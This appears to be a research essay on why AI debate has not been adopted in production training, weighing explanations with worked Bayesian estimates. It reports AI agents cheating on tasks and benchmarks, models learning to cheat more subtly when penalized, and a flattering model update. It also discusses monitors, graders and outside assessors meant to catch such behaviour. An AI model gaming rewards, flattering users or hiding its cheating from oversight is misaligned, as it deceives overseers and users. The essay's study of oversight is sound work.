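Verifiable rewards had already replaced human judgment on some of the tasks where RLHF was most likely to fail. The students who evaluated programs for Wen and colleagues were wrong nearly half the time after the model was trained with RLHF, but a good set of tests could have settled most of those cases. By moving mathematics and code to rewards computed by programs, developers removed what might have been debate's most obvious early use. Liu and colleagues note that human and AI feedback remain the main methods for tasks that programs can't check.

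When programs turned out to be exploitable too, OpenAI temporarily paused reinforcement learning on some of its latest models, improved the rewards for safe behavior and expanded its automated monitoring, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers. OpenAI is also making more use of graders that look at how a model completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

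These graders and monitors do some of a critic's work by looking for faults that a simple check would miss. But like the self-critique Irving described, they leave out the contest between debaters. Astral Codex Ten also relays a distinction drawn by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, between automated checks, which models can hack outright, and grading by rubric, which they can only flatter or game. If that is right, replacing tests with rubrics makes cheating subtler but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

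Some researchers turned to debate. Google DeepMind conducted its August 2026 training study because of failures of AI feedback, though no production use is known to have followed.

The simpler repairs may be working, at least for some developers. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a benchmark of 25 scenarios that measures how often AI agents cheat. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated at least 10% of the time. The benchmark doesn't show which changes produced the low rates, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have used debate in production.

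Even the lowest rate would matter for an agent that has many chances to cheat. If it had 100 independent chances like those in the benchmark, the probability of cheating at least once would be

$$1-0.992^{100}\approx 55\%$$

At 4.1%, the probability is about 98%. The benchmark can also count only the cheating its designers know how to detect. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano argued that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. If so, a falling rate of visible cheating could partly mean that cheating has become harder to detect.

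### Should these failures have led to debate?

A lack of visible failure was probably not the only thing keeping debate out of production. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw a product update because human feedback had failed, and then found that its training had rewarded cheating. Both times it changed its training or its tests, but it isn't known to have used debate.

This is only moderate evidence against the explanation. Suppose the chance of a known adoption within 20 months of the GPT-4o failure would be 50% if the explanation were the whole truth and 5% if it were false. Seeing no adoption then multiplies the odds of the explanation by 0.50/0.95, which cuts them nearly in half. But debate isn't really meant for the failures that developers noticed, since users could recognize flattery, and engineers could recognize a copied program once they looked at what the model had done.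 If that lowers the 50% to 20%, the odds fall by only about a sixth.

Of these failures, only the one that Wen and colleagues found needed an answer key to detect, and they found it in small models. No developer has reported that a released model's ratings rose on a hard task while experts who later checked the answers found no improvement. A defender of the explanation can therefore fairly say that the decisive test hasn't happened yet, but this reply makes the explanation hard to refute, because people are least likely to notice the failures that would test it.

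A developer could also know about a serious failure and still try easier repairs first. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the CriticGPT paper at OpenAI and now leads a safety research team at Anthropic, defends this approach in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Adding a test for flattery takes much less work than setting up a debate between two models, and it deals with flattery more directly.

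In a November interview summarized in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A month earlier, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he had predicted that RLHF "will probably break down at some point," and thought it unclear which alternative would work. Christiano helped invent both RLHF and debate and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he has no obvious reason to understate what either can do.

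If Christiano is right, a developer concerned mainly with its next few releases has little reason to switch to debate, whatever it believes about the longer term. Developers would then be passing over debate because they have easier remedies for the failures they see, not because they have seen none. They would adopt it only when those remedies stopped working and debate offered something better, so debate's cost and experimental results are also part of the explanation.

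Adoption also takes time. OpenAI took about three years to get from its first finished project using RLHF on language models to InstructGPT. A similar delay after the GPT-4o failure would last until 2028, and the first good evidence that debate slows reward hacking in training appeared only in August 2026. Yet developers can act much faster when a remedy is ready. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and changed its rewards and monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. If debate would take years to adopt, that is mostly because it isn't ready, which is due more to weak experimental results than to a shortage of visible failures.

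Theory is missing for the repairs too, since nobody has proved that rubrics, reasoning judges or monitors lead models to give correct answers. Liu and colleagues had shown by March 2026 that rubrics and reasoning judges could both fail in training, but OpenAI still expanded its use of graders and monitors that summer. Under pressure from a serious failure, it chose methods it could put in place quickly and measure, whether or not they came with a guarantee.

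## What developer behavior would tell the explanations apart

All five explanations fit the fact that debate hasn't reached production, so that fact doesn't distinguish them. What developers do when circumstances change is more informative. If one obstacle goes away while the others stay, and a developer then starts training with debate, that obstacle probably kept the developer from using debate earlier.

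### Six observations

The table shows how likely each observation would be if one explanation alone were true. "Uptake" means that a leading developer starts using debate as a source of reward in production training and the public learns of it within about two years.

| Observation | Missing theory | Product value | Weak results | Cost | No visible failure | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
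| Uptake after a new proof, with no new experiment | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Missing theory from the rest |
| Uptake after a good experiment, with no new proof | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Mainly weak results from missing theory |
| Uptake when computing gets cheaper | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Cost from the rest |
| Uptake after a public failure of feedback | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Mainly visible failure from missing theory, weak results and cost |
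| Adoption of other methods with the same theoretical gap | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Missing theory from the rest |
| Use of debate only on hard-to-check tasks | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Nothing |

If developers adopted debate after a new proof, with nothing else having changed, that would be the best evidence that missing theory had held it back, because a proof doesn't make debate cheaper or raise a model's scores. But theorists now publish so often that any adoption will follow some recent proof, so timing alone can't show that the proof was the cause. Besides the protocols of 2023, 2025 and 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites theory from 2025 and 2026 on differences in capability and on how much human input reliable oversight needs.

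The system's design would be a better clue. An engineer is unlikely to come up with the rules of the October 2026 protocol, such as the random draw of subclaims, without the proof. If a production system used the random draw, its developer probably relied on the theory. By contrast, Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment used a solution and a short critique, a format that needs no theorem.

If developers adopted debate after a successful experiment, either weak earlier results or a lack of product value could explain why they hadn't adopted it before, because an experiment can show both that a method works and that customers would notice the difference. An experiment that showed only a safety benefit would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose debate reduced reward hacking but didn't improve the answers customers see. A developer that adopted it anyway must have been waiting for evidence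 that it worked rather than for a better product.

A fall in the price of computing would be a weak test of the cost explanation, because it would make the alternatives cheaper too. If AI feedback costs $1 million for a training run and debate costs $2.6 million, halving the price of computing cuts the difference from $1.6 million to $0.8 million, but debate still costs 2.6 times as much. A developer racing its competitors might spend the savings on more ordinary reinforcement learning. A better test would be an engineering advance that lowered the ratio, such as a critic that needs little private reasoning. The cost explanation has already been partly tested, since developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than in 2022 and there is still no public sign of debate in production.

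A public failure counts as a test of the explanations only if debate could plausibly have prevented it. A good test would be a released model whose ratings rose on difficult legal or scientific work while experts found more errors in that work. The flattery in GPT-4o didn't qualify, since users could see it for themselves.

Developers have adopted other methods with the same theoretical gap, including AI feedback. This counts against the missing-theory explanation but doesn't help much in choosing among the other four.

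Using debate only on hard-to-check tasks fits every explanation. Programs already supply rewards for much of mathematics and code, so a developer would probably start with hard-to-check tasks whichever obstacle had just disappeared. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists summaries of long documents, summaries of a coding agent's work, open-ended research and judgments about values as tasks where methods like debate are most needed.

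Which of those tasks a developer chose could still help tell the explanations apart. The proofs cover conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, but not those that depend on every step of a long chain. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a social science paper and defends a statistical assumption by citing published studies. If a developer used debate for literature reviews but not for long chains of argument, the theory probably influenced the decision, because existing experiments give little reason to draw the line there. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends debate only as a targeted tool for tasks with checkable answers, and asks for more validation before anyone applies the result to fuzzier tasks.

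Uptake would be much stronger evidence than no uptake. Suppose the chance of uptake within two years of a proof is 30% if missing theory was the obstacle and 2% if it wasn't. Uptake would then multiply the odds of missing theory by 15, while no uptake would multiply them by only 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. Even 30% may be too high. Resolution wrote in its launch announcement that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. A sound and relevant proof could go unused because nobody had turned it into software.

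### A worked update

Bayes' rule turns such judgments into numbers. This example uses invented probabilities and assumes that exactly one of five explanations is right, with each starting at 20%. The observation is that a developer adopted AI feedback even though it has the same theoretical gap as debate.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of adopting AI feedback if it is right | After |
|---|---|---|---|
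| Missing theory (developers demand guarantees) | 20% | 0.2 | 6.9% |
| Product value | 20% | 0.8 | 27.6% |
| Weak results | 20% | 0.6 | 20.7% |
| Cost | 20% | 0.6 | 20.7% |
| No visible failure | 20% | 0.7 | 24.1% |

The calculation for missing theory is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.2\times(0.2+0.8+0.6+0.6+0.7)}=\frac{0.04}{0.58}\approx 6.9\%$$

The other four hardly move relative to one another, because AI feedback would have been fairly likely under any of them.

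The result depends heavily on the 0.2. A developer could still adopt AI feedback if it wants proofs only for methods meant for answers nobody can check. Raising the 0.2 to 0.5 leaves missing theory at 15.6%, and lowering it to 0.05 leaves 1.8%. Someone who instead began at 50% for missing theory and 12.5% for each other explanation would end at about 23%.

These numbers all apply to developers who refuse to train without a guarantee. If missing theory instead worked by discouraging researchers, it would give developers no reason to avoid AI feedback. A chance of 0.65 would then make more sense than 0.2, and the update would lower the probability of the missing-theory explanation only from 20% to 19.4%.

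Developers also released RLHF without a proof, but this is almost the same evidence again, because a company that has accepted one unproven method is likely to accept another. Updating a second time with the same five chances would count that evidence twice and push the probability of missing theory down to 2.1%. Suppose instead that the first update is for RLHF and lowers the probability to 6.9%. A developer that demanded guarantees but had made an exception for RLHF might then adopt AI feedback with probability 0.7. With the other chances unchanged, the second update leaves missing theory at 7.0%.

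### When several causes combine

The 6.9% is the probability that missing theory was the only cause, assuming there was only one. It does not measure the probability that missing theory mattered at all. A developer could have faced weak results and high costs in the same year. Five obstacles that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, and the worked update considered only the five with exactly one obstacle.

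A but-for test suits this situation better. An obstacle passes the test if a developer would have adopted debate had that obstacle alone been absent.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each obstacle had its own chance of being enough to stop a developer in 2023: 20% for missing theory, 50% for product value, 80% for weak results, 30% for cost and 50% for the lack of visible failures. Suppose also that these chances are independent. Missing theory passes the test only if it was enough to stop the developer and none of the others was:

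$$0.2\times 0.5\times 0.2\times 0.7\times 0.5 = 0.7\%$$

Weak results are the only obstacle stopping the developer 11.2% of the time, and exactly one of the five obstacles, whichever it is, stops the developer 18.7% of the time. At least one does so 97.2% of the time, so in about four out of five cases of non-adoption, two or more obstacles were each sufficient, and removing any one of them would have changed nothing. Someone who removed only one obstacle at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. Removing obstacles in pairs as well would avoid this mistake, for example by asking what a developer would have done with both strong results and a low price.

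The obstacles aren't really independent, either, because missing theory may have contributed to the weak results. Barnes and Christiano began looking at other approaches after failing to fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. The test therefore has to specify when the theory is fixed. A fix in 2020 might have kept OpenAI's project going and led to better experiments, while the same fix in late 2026 would leave a developer with the experiments it already has.

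To test the product-value explanation, we should ask whether developers would have used debate if it had promised to improve a product as much as RLHF did. Imagining that RLHF had failed would be the wrong test. Debate needs much of the same machinery, including reinforcement learning and a model that predicts human verdicts, so a failure of RLHF would probably have held debate back too.

Applied to 2023, the test comes out differently for each obstacle:

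- Missing theory probably fails, because the models of that year argued poorly and a complete proof wouldn't have changed that.
- A lower price would have run into the same problem.
- A visible failure of human feedback might have created demand for a remedy, but debate wasn't ready to meet it.
- Strong results on realistic work are the likeliest to pass, judging by OpenAI's plan to give CriticGPT to its raters after good tests.
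- Product value is hard to test separately, because debate could hardly have improved a product much without producing strong results.

These are judgments about a world nobody observed, and records from inside the companies could overturn them.

### Records that would settle more

The most useful evidence would be an internal document recording a developer's decision to start, stop or refuse work on debate. Outsiders have occasionally seen similar material. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents deserve the most trust because they weren't written to answer an outsider's questions.

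Even so, people write internal documents to persuade their managers, and they may list "no theoretical guarantee" as a routine risk. The most useful evidence would be a stated condition for trying debate again, because it would show what the decision-makers thought was preventing its use. A note that the company should return to debate "once judges stop favoring long critiques" would point to experimental results, while a note that it should return once there is a proof covering limited debaters would point to theory.

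Budgets are hard to fake, but they don't show why a developer spent the money as it did. Spending almost nothing on debate would fit all five explanations. A rejected proposal that listed its cost would be more informative, particularly if the company spent the same amount on another method that month. If steady spending on debate stopped soon after a set of measurements, that would suggest the results were disappointing.

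Records of abandoned training runs could show how debate failed. Each kind of failure leaves different evidence:

- If the critic won nearly every debate while the judge's accuracy fell, the models had exploited the judge.
- If accuracy rose but AI feedback did as well for less money, cost or weak results would be the better explanation.
- If false answers survived because neither debater could find the flaw in a long argument, the theoretical problem had appeared in practice.

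Evidence of obfuscation would be especially valuable. Irving has written that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. He hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to provoke it. A large private training run might already have provoked it by accident. The numbers in a run's records are fairly trustworthy, but developers may not keep the records of a failed run for long, and a run can also stop because of a software bug rather than obfuscation.

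Interviews with the people who ended debate projects could fill in what the documents leave out. The main problem is that memories change. Someone who stopped a project in 2021 because the models couldn't argue may since have read five years of papers on obfuscated arguments, and may now remember theory as the reason. An interviewer should first ask who attended the meeting, which results they had seen, and what the team worked on the following month, and only then ask why the project ended. It also helps to interview people separately and to compare the accounts of those who left the company with the accounts of those who stayed.

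Much of the public evidence already consists of recollections, mostly from Irving and Christiano. Both helped invent debate, so they know the subject well, but neither is neutral. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which set out to raise an initial $100–150 million for work that relies heavily on theory. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) contains Irving's August 2026 discussion of scalable oversight with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI model merged the output of five transcription services, and about six hours of human editing followed. The result is good enough for following an argument, but a claim that depends on a single word should be checked against the recording.

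Companies' public reasons deserve the least trust, especially when they appear years later. A company might say "We were waiting for a guarantee" whether or not it was true, because that sounds more responsible than "it didn't help the product." A public reason that embarrasses the company is stronger evidence than one that flatters it. Suppose a company would publicly blame missing theory 60% of the time if that was the real reason and 40% of the time if it wasn't. The statement would then multiply the odds that missing theory was the real reason by 1.5. A memo from the week of the decision might give that reason 50% of the time if it was true and 5% of the time if it wasn't, which would multiply the odds by 10.

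### What the outside assessors can see

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine some of their internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about training and computing is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows evaluators more than it makes public, and the evaluators publish their evidence and conclusions.

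Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

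OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations. The terms differ, and some assessors would be more likely than others to notice if OpenAI used debate in production training.

| Assessor and developer | What the assessor examines | Main limit for finding debate |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact some details |
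| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether training rewarded subversion, and whether tests and monitors would catch it | Covers only agreed models, claims and periods |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

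Apollo Research looks best placed to see whether OpenAI uses debate in training. It will receive relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Debate should be easy to recognize in such data. One model's output would attack another's answer, and a higher reward for one would mean a lower reward for the other, for example 0.7 for the answer and 0.3 for the attack. Apollo will also see records of interventions in training, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These might show when OpenAI changed a source of reward, and perhaps why.

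METR could find the same pattern in the outputs of the run it examines. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will have access to many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, but for six weeks and a different purpose. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

None of these projects aims to find out why a developer chose one training method over another. The records of a production run show which rewards the developer used, but they don't necessarily mention the methods it rejected. An assessor would have to ask employees about those, which is difficult at OpenAI. Apollo may speak only with employees OpenAI has authorized, although it can suggest names. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo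 can disclose the refusal.

Informal records are also unavailable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Staff could easily have discussed dropping a research project there. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Employees may also be cautious about sharing information. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration.

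An assessor's failure to mention debate would therefore be weak evidence that a developer never tried it, partly because assessors can have little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. An abandoned debate run from 2021 would be even harder to find, since nobody would be looking for it.

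An assessor could get around some of these limits by asking whether any production model has been rewarded for winning an argument before a judge, and whether anyone proposed this. Yes-or-no answers would reveal little that a competitor could use, so a developer would have a weaker case for redacting them. They would also replace the current guesswork about how often developers disclose their methods.

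### A test in progress

Recent work on debate already provides a test of two of the explanations. Prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025, and Google DeepMind's training results came 14 months later. During those 14 months, developers had a new proof but no comparable training result, and no known production use followed. This is only weak evidence against missing theory, because 14 months is short and the first version of the proof contained an error.

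Since then the test has become harder to read. The training results appeared in August 2026 and the stronger proof in October, so a developer that adopts debate in 2027 will have seen both. The format of its system would then matter more than the date. These invented chances show how much each outcome could reveal:

| Outcome by December 31, 2027 | If missing theory is the obstacle | If weak results are the obstacle |
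|---|---|---|
| Production use with a simple critique, as in the August experiment | 2% | 20% |
| Production use with the rules of the October proof | 15% | 1% |
| No known production use | 83% | 79% |

If a developer is known to have used simple critique in production training by the end of 2027, that would favor the weak-results explanation by 10 to 1. Known use of the rules from the proof would favor the missing-theory explanation by 15 to 1. The most likely outcome is that there will still be no known use, which would barely change the odds, so the question may well remain largely unsettled.

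Each side could also explain away a disappointing outcome. Someone who blames missing theory can reply that the October proof was still incomplete, because it doesn't show that training finds the honest strategies. Resolution likewise calls debate useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. Someone who blames weak results can reply that two points in competition mathematics was never enough. Both sides should therefore say in advance what proof or result would be enough.

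The missing theory could be a proof covering judges who make systematic errors, together with evidence that training comes close to the debate game's equilibrium. The missing experiment could be a trial in which experts check a debate-trained model's answers to 1,000 hard questions about contracts or research. If that model were right at least five percentage points more often than one trained with AI feedback on the same computing budget, something other than missing experiments would have to explain why a developer still showed no interest.

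Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, expect developers to become "increasingly likely" to train against protocols like debate as tasks outrun direct supervision. Without a date or a probability, almost any outcome would fit that forecast. The following estimates are rough, but time can prove them wrong:

- **By June 30, 2027:** there is a 40% chance that a leading developer publishes a debate training run on work without an answer key. Google DeepMind's researchers plan to continue and name such tasks as an important next step.
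- **By December 31, 2027:** there is about a 10% chance of public evidence that debate in the simple critique format helped train a released model, and about a 2% chance for a system built on the October proof.
- **By August 31, 2029:** there is a 30% chance of known production use in any format. This date allows three years from the August experiment, somewhat longer than RLHF took to get from OpenAI's first finished language-model project in 2019 to InstructGPT in early 2022.

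If the trial on harder work happens before 2029, a clear success would justify raising the 2029 estimate to at least 50%, and a clear failure would justify cutting it to 10% or less. If the trial succeeded and developers still didn't use debate by 2029, weak results would no longer be a good explanation, and cost or the lack of visible failures would become more likely. A new proof alone should hardly change the estimate, unless a developer had already committed to using debate once it had one.
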